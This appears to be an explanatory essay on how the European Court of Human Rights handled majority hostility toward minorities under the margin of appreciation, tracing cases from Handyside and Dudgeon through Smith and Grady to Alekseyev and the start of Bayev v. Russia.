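# Majority Prejudice and National Latitude: Alekseyev, Bayev and Fedotova v. Russia, and What They Imply for AI

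## What is the margin of appreciation, and how did the Court treat hostile majorities before 2010?

The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) is a treaty in which European states promise to secure a list of basic rights for everyone within their jurisdiction. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in 1950. The European Court of Human Rights (the Court), in Strasbourg, hears complaints from people who say a state has violated these rights, and its judgments bind the state concerned. Forty-six states are now parties to the Convention. Russia was a party from 1998 until 2022.

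The margin of appreciation is the latitude the Court leaves national authorities in deciding how to secure or restrict a right. The Court often has to judge measures that most people in the country support, but it also has to protect unpopular minorities. It worked out how to reconcile national latitude with that protection case by case, in rulings on a Danish schoolbook, gay members of an air force and a church service in a park. It later drew on those rulings in deciding complaints about the treatment of gay people in Russia.

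### The rights and the steps of review

Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, and Article 11 protects freedom of peaceful assembly and association. In each article, the first paragraph states the right, and the second allows a state to restrict it if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a listed purpose (a "legitimate aim") and is "necessary in a democratic society". The lists differ a little, but each includes preventing disorder or crime, protecting health or morals, and protecting the rights of others.

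Article 14 forbids discrimination, but only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. A complainant therefore pairs it with another article, for instance by arguing that a city let other groups march but refused permission to gay groups. When the Court has already found a breach of the other article, it often declines to examine Article 14 separately.

A complainant must first exhaust the remedies available in the national courts. A Chamber of seven judges then normally decides the case, and a Grand Chamber of seventeen can rehear the most important cases. In the Court's earlier decades, the judges heard such cases in plenary session.

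The Court reviews cases under Articles 8, 10 and 11 in a fixed order. It first asks whether the state interfered with the right, which governments sometimes deny. Russia once argued that a pastor whom a town had barred from worshipping in its park could still worship indoors, and the Court replied that his complaint was about the park. The Court then asks whether the interference was lawful, meaning that it had a basis in national law, and whether it had a legitimate aim. Dominic McGoldrick, a professor of human rights law at Nottingham, writes in his article *A Defence of the Margin of Appreciation* (2016) that states usually pass both of these tests, so most disputes are about whether the interference was necessary.

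To be necessary in a democratic society, a restriction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim, and the state must give "relevant and sufficient" reasons for it. The Court treats "necessary" as weaker than "indispensable" but much stronger than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". Its standard formula lists pluralism, tolerance and broadmindedness among the hallmarks of a democratic society, which makes it awkward for a government to argue that a restriction is necessary because people will not tolerate a minority.

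Some complaints concern a state's failure to act. A state can have a duty to take steps to secure a right, called a positive obligation, as well as a duty to leave people alone. In these cases there is no interference to test, so the Court asks whether the state struck a fair balance between the competing interests. McGoldrick writes that states have a wide margin in choosing the steps, taking into account the needs and resources of the community and of individuals.

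### Why the Court defers

The Court explained why it defers to national authorities in the *Handyside case* (1976). Richard Handyside, a London publisher, had prepared an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with a twenty-six-page section on sex. After press coverage and complaints to the Director of Public Prosecutions, police seized about 1,200 of the 20,000 copies printed. English courts found the book obscene, fined Handyside £50 and had the seized copies destroyed. The Court held by thirteen votes to one that Britain had not breached Article 10.

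Its reasoning, at § 48, has two parts. First, the Convention makes each state primarily responsible for securing rights, and the Court comes in only after national remedies have failed, a principle lawyers call subsidiarity. Second, the judges found no uniform European conception of morals in the states' laws, and views varied from place to place and were changing fast. National authorities, through their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", were in principle better placed than an international judge to say what morals required and whether a penalty was necessary to protect them.

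The Court immediately limited the margin, which goes "hand in hand with a European supervision" (§ 49), and the Court makes the final decision on whether a restriction is compatible with the Convention. In the same paragraph, it held that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb the State or any sector of the population". Defenders of unpopular speech have relied on that sentence ever since, although the ruling itself upheld an obscenity conviction.

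In *Handyside*, letters, press articles and interventions by members of Parliament seem to have had some influence on the decision to seize the book (§ 52), and the applicant called the atmosphere close to hysteria. The Court relied on the judgement of an English appeal court, which had heard sixteen expert witnesses over five days and concluded that the book would harm many of its young readers, and did not infer that morals were a pretext. Judge Hermann Mosler, the one dissenter on Article 10, accepted both the margin and the aim. He objected that about nine in ten copies had circulated freely, so the measures could not have protected anybody much.

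The argument from knowledge has a gap that the facts of that case did not expose. Officials in London or Belfast know better than a judge in Strasbourg what people around them believe, but that does not necessarily make them better at judging whether the belief is a good enough reason to burden someone, particularly when those burdened would be few and unpopular.

### What widens and narrows the margin

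The width of the margin determines how closely the Court reviews a national decision. If the margin is wide, the Court may accept the decision unless it was manifestly unreasonable. The Court expects the state to give very weighty reasons when the margin is narrow, and something close to a presumption of a violation can arise. McGoldrick stresses that the Court still supervises states when it grants them a wide margin, and that they quite often lose even then.

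The margin narrows when a particularly important part of a person's existence or identity is at stake. It also narrows when a restriction falls on a vulnerable group that has suffered considerable discrimination in the past. McGoldrick lists sex, race, sexual orientation and mental disability among the grounds on which the Court has taken this approach. Based on the cases, he explains that the Court does this because past prejudice tends to produce laws that treat everyone in the group alike, without looking at the individual. The margin widens when a case raises a question about the requirements of morals, or when the state has to weigh one Convention right against another.

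The margin also depends on European consensus, meaning broad, though not necessarily unanimous, agreement among the laws of the Convention states. The Court gives a state less room to depart from an approach that most others share, and more room when their laws diverge. It looks mainly at statutes and official practice, so a consensus can exist despite considerable public disagreement. Consensus does not decide a case alone. When Handyside pointed out that the Schoolbook circulated freely in most member states, the Court answered, at § 57, that each state had acted in the light of the views prevailing on its own territory.

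Governments later added the doctrine to the Convention's preamble through Protocol 15, which took effect in 2021. McGoldrick's companion article, *Affording States a Margin of Appreciation*, quotes the new clause, under which states have the primary responsibility for securing the rights and a margin of appreciation in doing so, subject to the Court's supervision.

These considerations can conflict, as they did in a case the Court decided in 1981 on a law against gay sex. Such a law concerns identity, which narrows the margin, but its defenders present it as a question of morals, which widens it.

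### A closed shop and a criminal law

The Court's general statement about majorities comes from a labour dispute. British Rail had agreed a closed shop, which made union membership a condition of the job, and then dismissed three employees who refused to join. In *Young, James and Webster v. the United Kingdom*, decided in August 1981, the Court found a breach of Article 11. Few of the men's colleagues shared their view, but the Court held at § 63 that this did not decide the case. It has repeated the passage many times, including in *Bączkowski and Others v. Poland* (2007), where it said that individual interests must sometimes give way to those of a group, but "democracy does not simply mean that the views of the majority must always prevail". The Court added that minorities must receive fair and proper treatment and that nobody may abuse a dominant position.

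This principle requires a balance, but the Court did not say how to strike it. The minority was also an unusual one for a human rights court, consisting of three railwaymen with an unpopular opinion about unions.

Two months later the Court decided the *Dudgeon case* (1981). Jeffrey Dudgeon, a shipping clerk in Belfast, complained that Northern Ireland still made sex between men a crime. An Act of 1861 set a maximum penalty of life imprisonment for "buggery", and an Act of 1885 set a maximum of two years for "gross indecency" between men. Consent was no defence. England and Wales had dropped these offences in 1967 for men over 21 acting in private, and Scotland followed in 1980. The Council of Europe's *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* recounts that police had searched Dudgeon's house, taken his letters and diaries, and questioned him about his sex life for four and a half hours.

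The British government published a draft reform in 1978 and invited comment, but later dropped the plan. A large majority of those who replied were opposed, including senior judges, district councils and Orange Lodges, the local branches of a Protestant fraternity. The Democratic Unionist Party collected nearly 70,000 signatures on a petition to "Save Ulster from Sodomy", and Roman Catholic bishops feared a decline in moral standards. But the Standing Committee of the Church of Ireland's General Synod accepted decriminalisation, while denying that homosexuality was an acceptable norm.

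Those numbers make majority opposition look clearer than it was. An official advisory commission reported in 1977 that only a few people would strongly oppose bringing the law into line with England's. A poll in January 1978 found respondents evenly split, though its question combined divorce and homosexuality. The minister who dropped the reform in July 1979 told Parliament that he could not say with certainty what most people felt, only that a substantial body of opinion was against change. The consultation in Northern Ireland counted only those who cared enough to write in, and it showed much more hostility than the poll did.

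The Court found a breach of Article 8 by fifteen votes to four. At § 57 the judges accepted that many responsible people in Northern Ireland sincerely believed reform would damage the moral fabric of society, and that the authorities could legitimately take this into account. The summary *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* in Global Health Rights, a database of case law, therefore goes too far in describing the judges as having rejected the need to take public opinion into account. At §§ 60 and 61 they held that public opinion, though relevant, was not sufficient to justify the law. The law reached into a most intimate part of private life, so the state needed particularly serious reasons for it. Most European states no longer thought it necessary or appropriate to punish such conduct, and the authorities in Northern Ireland themselves rarely enforced the law against consenting adults. The shock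 some people would feel at the private acts of others could not by itself warrant criminal penalties.

Judge Mehmed Zekia, who had sat in *Handyside*, thought the majority had abandoned it. In his dissent, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, he recalled the holding that there is no uniform European conception of morals and that national authorities know the prevailing standards best. He wrote that nobody could dispute that the moral climate in Northern Ireland was against changing the law.

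The two rulings are easier to reconcile than Zekia allowed. The English courts in 1971 were protecting children from a book written for children. The law in Belfast governed what adults did with each other in private, where the people it was meant to protect from offence were not present. Zekia was right that nothing had changed since 1976 about who knew Northern Irish morals best, but the Court now let that knowledge justify less. The Court also treated the opponents of reform with respect, as people with a conviction, and did not need to ask whether that conviction was a prejudice.

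### Soldiers' attitudes as evidence

It asked that question in *Smith and Grady v. the United Kingdom* (1999). The Royal Air Force had discharged Jeanette Smith and Graeme Grady solely because they were gay, under a policy that excluded all gay people from the armed forces whatever their conduct. Both had excellent records. Smith had served for over five years, and her superiors had recommended her for promotion. Grady was a sergeant with fourteen years' service and a high-security posting in Washington. Service police had questioned both in detail about their sexual practices.

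Britain defended the policy by arguing that other soldiers would react badly to gay colleagues. It made no moral case and accepted that gay men and women were as brave, dependable and skilled as anyone else. In 1995 the Ministry of Defence had set up a Homosexuality Policy Assessment Team of civil servants and service representatives, which published a report of about 240 pages in February 1996. The team gave a questionnaire to 1,711 personnel chosen to represent the services, sent postal surveys to more than 13,000 others and got over half of them back, and held interviews and dozens of group discussions. It also invited letters, and 587 of the 639 it received opposed any change. The team reported overwhelming support for exclusion. It predicted that admitting openly gay colleagues would lead to ostracism, harassment, assaults and suspicions of favouritism, that morale would suffer, and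 that fighting power would fall as a result.

This was a stronger argument from majority opinion than anything in *Dudgeon*. The government had measured opinion on a large scale, in the group directly affected, and had tied it to a concrete harm. It argued that even if the attitudes rested partly on a lack of tolerance, the risk to effectiveness was real (§ 78). Smith and Grady replied that the risk consisted only of prejudice, that the forces were punishing the victims of that prejudice, and that by the same logic an army could exclude black recruits if enough white soldiers objected to them (§ 83).

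The Court first questioned the quality of the survey (§ 95). Ministry staff and service personnel had carried it out, only a very small proportion of the forces had taken part, many of the methods were not anonymous, and many of the questions seemed to suggest answers favourable to the policy. The Court could have relied on these narrower grounds alone, but it went on to assume that the views were representative and found that the predicted problems were "founded solely upon the negative attitudes of heterosexual personnel" (§ 96).

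Paragraph 97 of the judgment contains the holding that later cases build on. The soldiers' attitudes ranged from stereotyped hostility to vague unease and may have been sincere. To the extent that they represented "a predisposed bias on the part of a heterosexual majority against a homosexual minority", the Court held that they could not, of themselves, justify Britain's treatment of the applicants, any more than similar attitudes towards people of another race, origin or colour could.

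The words "to the extent that" leave room for objections that are not bias, though the Court offered no test for telling the two apart. "Of themselves" also allows for a state that can show something beyond the attitudes. The Court had already accepted, at § 89, that a state may restrict soldiers' private lives where there is a real threat to operational effectiveness, if it substantiates the threat with specific examples. Britain had no examples because, it argued, it discharged gay personnel before any damage could occur. The Court found this explanation insufficient (§ 99).

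The Court thought it reasonable to assume that a change of policy would cause some difficulties, as the arrival of women and racial minorities seemed to have done (§ 100). It directed the remedy at the people causing the trouble (§ 102). The army already had a strict code of conduct and disciplinary rules against racial and sexual harassment, backed by training, and Britain had not shown that the same means would fail here. The government objected that rules on conduct could not help, because merely knowing a colleague's orientation would harm morale. The Court replied that if negative attitudes could not justify the policy, they could not justify rejecting an alternative to it either. It also cited the assessment team's own finding that British troops serving with allied forces showed "robust indifference" to those forces' gay soldiers.

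The Court's reasoning relied heavily on the comparison with race, but the Court offered little argument for it. The closest it came was a remark at § 93 that the applicants had lost their careers because of "innate personal characteristics", whereas the Turkish officer in an earlier case had lost his because of his conduct. The government had insisted that homosexuality raised problems of a kind and intensity that race did not. The Court was willing to assume this and still found that the same rules might work. It also drew support from European consensus, since only a small minority of European states still had a blanket ban, and it refused to overlook this merely because the changes were recent (§ 104). It found a breach of Article 8 and suggested, at § 121, that treatment based on this sort of bias could in principle be degrading under Article 3, although what Smith and Grady had suffered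 was not severe enough.

### A service in the park and a march in Warsaw

In *Barankevich v. Russia* (2007), a case about religion, the Court said that a minority's exercise of its rights cannot depend on the majority's acceptance. The Court repeatedly used this sentence in later judgments about gay people. *Barankevich* was also its first judgment on freedom of assembly against Russia, as Roman Maranov notes in *Restricting the right to freedom of assembly* (2007).

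Petr Barankevich was the pastor of the "Christ's Grace" Church of Evangelical Christians in Chekhov, a town in the Moscow region. In September 2002 he asked the town council for permission to hold a two-hour service in public. The council refused and told him to use the church's own premises. The town court upheld the refusal on 11 October 2002, reasoning that the church practised a religion different from that of most local residents, that the district had more than twenty religious organisations, and that a public service by one of them might cause discontent and disorder. The regional court dismissed his appeal in November.

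The Court accepted that the ban had a legal basis and that preventing disorder was a legitimate aim, but it rejected the claim that the ban was necessary. After restating the passage from *Young, James and Webster*, it added that when religious groups are in tension, the authorities must not remove the cause "by eliminating pluralism" but must ensure that the groups tolerate each other (§ 30). At § 31 it held that merely belonging to a minority faith could not justify interfering with the believers' rights. Allowing a minority to exercise its rights only on condition of "being accepted by the majority" would be incompatible with the Convention's underlying values, and such rights would be merely theoretical. The Court cited earlier judgments for the sentences before and after the one about acceptance by the majority, but none for that sentence, which suggests that it was putting the point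 in new words.

Nobody had suggested that the worshippers would be violent, so any disorder could come only from residents prepared to drive them out by force. The Court held that a state must take reasonable measures to let a lawful assembly go ahead in peace. The state has wide discretion over the means, but the Chekhov authorities had gone straight to a ban without even considering what resources they would need to contain a threat (§ 33). As in *Smith and Grady*, the Court expected the state to control the hostile party before restricting the target of the hostility. The Russian government also argued that it had to protect other residents from attempts to convert them. The Court answered that freedom of religion includes trying to convince one's neighbour.

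Twelve weeks earlier the Court had ruled on a march that concerned gay people directly. In *Bączkowski* the organisers of Equality Days in Warsaw had planned a march and several stationary assemblies for June 2005 to draw attention to discrimination against minorities, women and disabled people. On 20 May the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* published an interview with the mayor, Lech Kaczyński, later president of Poland. He said he had not read the request and would ban the demonstration whatever it said: "there will be no public propaganda of homosexuality". On 3 June an official acting in the mayor's name refused permission for the march because the organisers had not submitted a traffic plan. On 9 June the authorities also refused permission for stationary assemblies, partly on the ground that rival demonstrations might lead to violence. They allowed six of those rival events, including one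 against "propaganda for partnerships".

About 3,000 people marched anyway, under police protection. Polish appeal bodies quashed the refusals as unlawful, but too late to help the organisers. The Court still found an interference, because the organisers had taken a risk by defying an official ban and others might have stayed away (§§ 67–68). Because the refusals had broken Polish law, the Court found a breach of Article 11 at the second step of review and did not consider legitimate aim or necessity (§ 72). It also found discrimination under Article 14. The refusals mentioned only technical and safety reasons, but officials had issued them in the mayor's name after he had made his opinions public, and the Court thought it reasonable to surmise that those opinions had affected the outcome (§ 100).

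The unanimous judgment was a clear victory for the organisers, but it was narrower than it looks. The Court dealt with the hostility of an officeholder. Poland did not argue that public morals required a ban, and its own appeal bodies had already sided with the marchers. The Court had not yet had to decide a case in which a government banned such a march under its own law, its courts upheld the ban, and the government defended it in Strasbourg by citing what most of its citizens thought.

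Three cases against Russia raised that problem. *Alekseyev v. Russia* (2010) concerned Moscow's repeated bans on Pride marches. *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017) concerned laws against the "propaganda" of homosexuality among minors. *Fedotova and Others v. Russia*, which a Chamber decided in 2021 and the Grand Chamber in 2023, concerned the lack of any legal status for same-sex couples.

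## Why could public opposition not justify Moscow's bans on Pride marches?

In 2006 Nikolay Alekseyev, a gay rights activist, tried to hold a Pride march in Moscow. The city refused permission that year and in each of the next two years, and Russian courts upheld the refusals. In *Case of Alekseyev v. Russia* (2010), the government argued before the European Court of Human Rights that hostile crowds made the marches too dangerous and that the marches offended the morals of most Russians. A Chamber of the Court unanimously rejected both arguments, on grounds that depend on the facts to different degrees.

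### Three years of refusals

Alekseyev and his fellow organisers planned a march to draw attention to discrimination and call for tolerance. They chose 27 May, the anniversary of the day Russia decriminalised gay sex. Three months before they filed any paperwork, the mayor's press secretary announced that the city would not allow a gay parade "in any form", even one disguised as a human rights demonstration. The mayor, Yuri Luzhkov, said he would ban the parade because he did not want to stir up a society "ill-disposed to such occurrences of life" (§§ 7–8).

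In March Luzhkov's first deputy wrote to him that a parade would be contrary to health and morals and to the wishes of numerous petitioners, but that the federal law on assemblies gave the city no power to ban one, only to propose another time or place (§ 9). A week later Luzhkov ordered his officials to prevent any "gay-oriented" public action and asked for a media campaign that would use petitions from individuals and religious organisations (§ 10). The city was therefore planning to publicise opposition to the march before the organisers had given notice of it.

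The organisers gave notice on 15 May of a two-hour march by about 2,000 people through the city centre. Three days later the city refused, citing public order, health, morals and the rights of others. Officials referred to petitions from state bodies, religious denominations and Cossack elders, and predicted that protests could turn into riots. The organisers proposed a stationary picket in a park instead, but a district official refused that too. On the eve of the march Luzhkov told a radio station that "the Church, the Mosque and the Synagogue" were all against it, and that 99.9% of Moscow's population supported the ban (§ 16). A district court dismissed Alekseyev's complaint the same day.

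On 27 May he and about fifteen others went to lay flowers at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. By his account, they met about 150 riot police and about a hundred people protesting against the group. Police arrested him. Opponents attacked other members of the group who were on their way to the mayor's office, and he said police arrested about a hundred of the attackers (§§ 20–22).

The organisers expected 5,100 marchers in 2007. The city refused permission within a day, this time citing the previous year's violence. A small group of activists tried to demonstrate anyway on the day of the planned march, when the campaign group Human Rights Watch had observers in Moscow. According to its report *Russia* (2010), nationalists beat some of the activists severely and threw rocks and eggs at others, and the police took the attackers' side. Police held Alekseyev for twenty-four hours, and he had to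 pay a fine of 1,000 roubles for disobeying them.

In 2008 Alekseyev gave notice of 155 marches, on various dates and in various places. The city refused every one because of possible disorder (§§ 40–44). On 1 June he and a group of twenty still held a picket for about ten minutes.

### The government's case

The government told the Court that some of the petitions had threatened violence and that only a ban could have dealt with the risk. It claimed a wide margin of appreciation in keeping public order, citing among other authorities *Barankevich*, the case Russia had lost over the service in the park. It added that the Court would be acting as a "court of fourth instance" if it reassessed the risk itself (§§ 57–58).

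The government openly based its moral argument on the views of the majority. It argued that promoting homosexuality was incompatible with the religious doctrines of most of the population, that believers would take a parade as an intentional insult, and that the state had to take the requirements of the major religious associations into account. It said that Moscow, unlike Western cities, was not yet ready for gay parades, so officials had to be sensitive to public resentment (§ 62). Besides the petitions, it quoted a celebrity performer whose stage act exaggerated gay stereotypes and who thought that gay parades should not take place.

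The Russian government also argued that there was no European consensus on how far to accept homosexuality, so national authorities knew best what would insult local believers. It quoted *Dudgeon* on the diversity of moral values but rejected the Court's conclusion in that case (§ 61).

The government's most interesting argument was that bystanders, especially children, would see a march without choosing to. It asked the Court to treat gay parades like the exhibition in *Müller and Others v. Switzerland* (1988), where the Court had upheld restrictions on access to paintings that showed crude sexual relations, particularly between people and animals. The government said gay people could celebrate in private or in places with restricted access, and it listed twenty-four clubs, bars and similar venues in Moscow that operated undisturbed. *Dudgeon* did not resolve this argument, because that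 case concerned private acts and a march through the centre of Moscow is public by design.

### Threatened disorder

Russia did not dispute that it had interfered with freedom of assembly. The Court skipped the questions of lawfulness and legitimate aim because it thought the bans would fail the test of necessity in any case (§ 69). Alekseyev had a strong argument on lawfulness, the same one that Luzhkov's deputy had made in her letter. But a ruling on that ground, like the one in *Bączkowski*, would have left Russia free to pass a law allowing such bans and then ban the marches under it.

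The Court sorted the petitions by what the petitioners intended to do (§§ 72–76). The Orthodox Church had only objected to the marches and to homosexuality in general. The Court held that such objections were irrelevant to safety and could matter only to the argument about morals. The Supreme Mufti of Russia had announced mass protests, which were relevant to safety, and the authorities should have assessed such plans carefully when deciding how to police the event. A Muslim cleric in Nizhniy Novgorod had said that homosexuals must be stoned to death. The authorities could have prosecuted people who called for violence, but their only apparent reaction to the cleric was to ban the event he condemned. The Court held that by relying on such calls, the authorities "effectively endorsed" the intentions of people who meant to disrupt a peaceful demonstration unlawfully.

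The duty to protect a march from its opponents goes back to *Plattform "Ärzte für das Leben" v. Austria* (1988), in which counter-demonstrators had disrupted an open-air mass and march held by an association of anti-abortion doctors. *Simultaneous assemblies and counter-demonstrations* quotes the Court's holding that the right to counter-demonstrate cannot extend to inhibiting the right to demonstrate. Austria still won, because it had deployed many police along the route and states do not have to guarantee that their protection succeeds.

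In *Alekseyev* the Court held that the authorities cannot ban a march merely because a risk exists. They must first produce "concrete estimates of the potential scale of disturbance" to work out what resources they would need to contain it (§ 75).

Moscow had not estimated how many counter-protesters to expect. Based on what had happened in 2006, the Court put the potential number at about a hundred, which it called significant but "by no means overwhelming" for a city of that size. This step in the reasoning is weak, because those hundred people had turned out against a handful of activists with flowers after the city had already banned the march, and 2,000 marchers might have drawn a much larger crowd. But it was the city's job to produce a better figure, and it had three years to do so. Officials had not even reminded the petitioners to keep their protests within the law.

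The Court added that if every likelihood of a heated exchange justified a ban, society would lose the chance to hear differing views on any question that offends majority opinion (§ 77). It also doubted that safety had been the city's real concern, because Luzhkov's statements suggested that security risks, if they played any role, came second to public morals.

The Court has kept to this approach. Under the current rules, as summarised in its registry's *Guide on the case-law of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), the authorities must still produce concrete estimates before they can rely on a threat from counter-demonstrators. A state can also breach the Convention by letting a march go ahead without protecting it. In *Identoba and Others v. Georgia* (2015), the organiser had warned the police about likely abuse, but only a few officers came, and they moved away when the verbal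 attacks began. The Court found a violation in that case and in *Berkman v. Russia* (2020), where the police had also been passive.

Alekseyev took a separate complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. According to his account on the International Commission of Jurists' website, he had asked in July 2008 to picket the Iranian embassy in Moscow over the execution of gay people and minors in Iran. Russia argued that the subject would provoke a reaction and lead to disorder. The Committee rejected this argument in *Nikolai Alekseev v. Russian Federation* (2013). It found that "an unspecified and general risk of a violent counterdemonstration" is not sufficient to ban a demonstration, as quoted in *Alekseev v. Russian Federation* by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL). The Committee later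 adopted a general rule, summarised in ICNL's *General Comment No. 37*, that a state cannot restrict an assembly just because it provokes a hostile public reaction.

### Morals and the right to campaign

The Court was not convinced that the government could now substitute morals for security as the ban's legitimate aim, because Russian law did not make morals a ground for banning a public event and the national proceedings had focused on security (§ 79). This reasoning slightly favoured Alekseyev, since the city's first refusal had mentioned morals. The Court went on to hold that the ban was disproportionate to either aim.

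In § 81 of *Alekseyev*, the Court repeated its statement in *Barankevich* that a minority's exercise of its rights cannot be "conditional on its being accepted by the majority". This time it applied the principle to people whose neighbours, according to the government, considered them immoral.

If a minority's rights cannot depend on the majority's acceptance, the size of the majority does not matter. The judges in *Alekseyev* recorded Luzhkov's figure of 99.9% without testing it, whereas the Court in *Smith and Grady* had first questioned the survey.

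The comparison with the Swiss paintings failed on the facts (§ 82). The organisers planned to carry banners and make announcements through loudspeakers. The government did not dispute that they intended no nudity, sexually provocative behaviour or criticism of religion or public morals. The Court concluded from Luzhkov's remarks and the government's argument about clubs and bars that the authorities objected to the participants' wish to "openly identify themselves" as gay. An unwilling bystander would have seen people saying they were gay and asking for tolerance, and the Court did not treat that as something the state had to shield him from.

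The Court found that a European consensus had long existed on matters including the decriminalisation of homosexuality, service in the armed forces, parental rights, equality in tax and the right to take over a dead partner's tenancy (§ 83). It accepted that there was no consensus on same-sex marriage or on adoption by same-sex couples, where states kept a wide margin of appreciation. But it held that this was irrelevant, because giving gay people substantive rights is fundamentally different from recognising their right to campaign for those rights (§ 84). Other member states clearly recognised the right to campaign, and marches like Alekseyev's were commonplace in most of Europe.

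A government that does not allow same-sex marriage can cite its voters' opposition. If it could also cite that opposition to stop people from campaigning for same-sex marriage, the minority would lose its main peaceful means of changing voters' minds. The Court came close to this argument in § 86, where it held that only fair and public debate allows society to address such complex issues. Alekseyev had tried to start that debate, and "officials spontaneously expressing uninformed views which they considered popular" could not replace it.

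The distinction can also disadvantage gay people, though. A government could quote § 84 against a couple who wanted to marry, since the Court confirmed that states have more latitude over the right itself than over campaigning for it. The line is also blurred. The Court grouped the right to identify oneself openly as gay with the right to campaign, but people who want to live openly without campaigning need that freedom too.

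The Court then refused Russia the wide margin it had claimed. The Moscow authorities had considered only "the public opposition to the event, and the officials' own views on morals" (§ 85). The Court had no scientific evidence or sociological data suggesting that the mere mention of homosexuality, or open debate about the status of sexual minorities, would harm children or "vulnerable adults" (§ 86). It found a breach of Article 11.

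### What the discrimination finding adds

The Court also examined Article 14. The government denied any intention to discriminate. It accepted that sexual minorities existed and needed protection from discrimination, but argued that their "antagonistic relations with religious groups" could make it necessary to restrict their rights (§ 104). By that argument, a group would have fewer rights because others strongly disliked it.

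At § 108 the Court restated a test from *Kozak v. Poland*, decided earlier in 2010. When a state treats people differently because of their sexual orientation, its margin of appreciation is narrow, and it must show that the measure was necessary in the circumstances as well as generally suited to its aim. If its reasons are based solely on the applicant's orientation, the treatment is discrimination. At § 109 the Court found that the authorities had banned the marches mainly because they disapproved of demonstrations that they thought promoted homosexuality. It saw an "undeniable link" between Luzhkov's statements and the bans, whereas in *Bączkowski* it had only surmised such a link.

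The finding of discrimination concerns the motive for the bans. A city that banned every large march because it had too few police might breach Article 11, but it would not be discriminating against gay people. Moscow could not have removed the discrimination by adding a better risk assessment to a decision its mayor had announced months in advance. The Court did not compare Alekseyev's treatment with that of other groups who had asked to march in Moscow, which is a weakness in its reasoning, but the evidence of motive was probably strong enough without the comparison.

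Paul Johnson, in *'Homosexual propaganda' laws in the Russian Federation* (2015), treats this part of the judgment as another expression of the idea that a majority's predisposed bias cannot justify unequal treatment. That reading seems right, although the judges did not use the phrase "predisposed bias" from *Smith and Grady* and wrote about officials' disapproval rather than the majority's. The Court gave no weight to Luzhkov's claim that he spoke for nearly everyone in Moscow.

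The Court also found a breach of Article 13, which guarantees an effective remedy in the national courts. Organisers had to give notice between ten and fifteen days before an event, but the authorities did not have to reach a final decision before the event date, so a successful appeal would have come too late to help (§§ 98–99). All seven judges, including Anatoly Kovler, the judge elected in respect of Russia, agreed on all three violations. The Court awarded Alekseyev €12,000 of the €40,000 he had sought in damages, plus €17,510 for costs. The judgment became final on 11 April 2011, but Moscow went on refusing marches, and the Court ruled against Russia again in 2018.

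### Principle or missing risk assessment?

A cautious lawyer could read *Alekseyev* narrowly. The Court held twice that the authorities had not made an acceptable assessment of the relevant facts (§§ 85–86), and the lack of any risk estimate was central to its ruling on safety. On this reading, a city that assessed the facts properly could still ban a Pride march.

*Case of Rodina and Borisova v. Latvia* (2025) shows how authorities can adequately assess the risks of an event before banning it. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld bans on events planned in Riga in 2014, after Russia had taken control of Crimea. An association called Rodina had planned a demonstration and a "Russian march" to the Soviet victory monument, and Anda Borisova had planned a demonstration outside the Ukrainian embassy. The city obtained reports from the security police and discussed Rodina's plans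 with its representative, and a court held a hearing the day before the planned march. The Latvian courts based their assessment of the threat on specific and precise circumstances (§ 121). In 2010 a Latvian court had lifted an earlier ban on a Rodina march, partly because nobody had assessed whether the police could cope (§ 13), a question Moscow's courts never considered.

However, the Latvian authorities had more than a good risk assessment to support the ban. The Court gave overriding importance to Rodina's own intimidating slogans and videos, and held that calls for the superiority of one nation and aggressive war propaganda "have no place in a democratic society" (§§ 119–120). Public sensitivity carried some weight, since the Court noted that the date and the monument were controversial in Latvia (§ 114). But the Court did not hold that authorities may ban a peaceful march because other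 people are angry about it. It also did not hold this in *Eckert v. France* (2024), where it upheld a one-day ban covering one area of a city after violence at earlier protests by the same movement.

If Moscow had carefully estimated the risk in 2006 and found that its police could not protect 2,000 marchers on their chosen route, that might have justified moving the march, and perhaps even refusing it for that day. It could hardly have justified refusing 155 marches on different dates and in different places two years later. The lack of an assessment therefore mattered a good deal to the safety argument, but the Court also limited what an assessment could include. Disapproval does not count as a danger, and the state should respond to threats by policing or prosecuting the people who make them.

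No survey or petition would have helped the government's argument about morals, because more evidence of hostility would only have shown more clearly that it was making the marchers' rights depend on the majority's acceptance, which the Court did not allow. But the Court rejected the claim about harm to children because it had no evidence of such harm, so a government could still make the claim again and say that it had some.

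Johnson thinks the judgment's rejection of that claim is its most important contribution to the later dispute over "propaganda" laws, but he also notes that the Court emphasized the marchers' modest plans. The Court protected open debate and peaceful campaigning by people who promised not to be provocative. A government could argue that a same-sex couple kissing in the street was different, or that it did not object to marches and wanted only to control what children were told. The region of Ryazan had already passed a law of this second kind in April 2006, the month before Moscow refused the first march.

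## Why did the Court reject public morals as a defence of the ban on gay "propaganda"?

Ryazan's law of April 2006 restricted what people could say about homosexuality where children might hear it. Other regions passed similar laws, and in 2013 the Russian parliament made the ban national. Three activists fined for holding up banners complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Case of Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017), a Chamber held by six votes to one that the ban breached freedom of expression and was discriminatory. Russia had again argued that most of its people considered homosexuality immoral. In *Alekseyev* the Court had found Moscow's bans on marches out of proportion to any moral aim, but in *Bayev* it did not let the government rely on morals at all.

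### The laws and the banners

The Ryazan law prohibited "public activities aimed at promoting homosexuality (buggery and lesbianism)", under a heading that limited the ban to promotion among minors (§ 28). In December 2008 the region added a fine of 1,500 to 2,000 roubles for private citizens. Arkhangelsk passed a similar ban in September 2011. Neither provision defined promotion. St Petersburg's law of March 2012 also covered bisexuality and "transgenderism". It defined promotion as the "targeted and unchecked dissemination" of information that could harm minors' health, morals and spiritual development and give them a distorted image of the "social equivalence" of traditional and non-traditional marital relations (§ 31). It also introduced a penalty for promoting paedophilia (§ 16).

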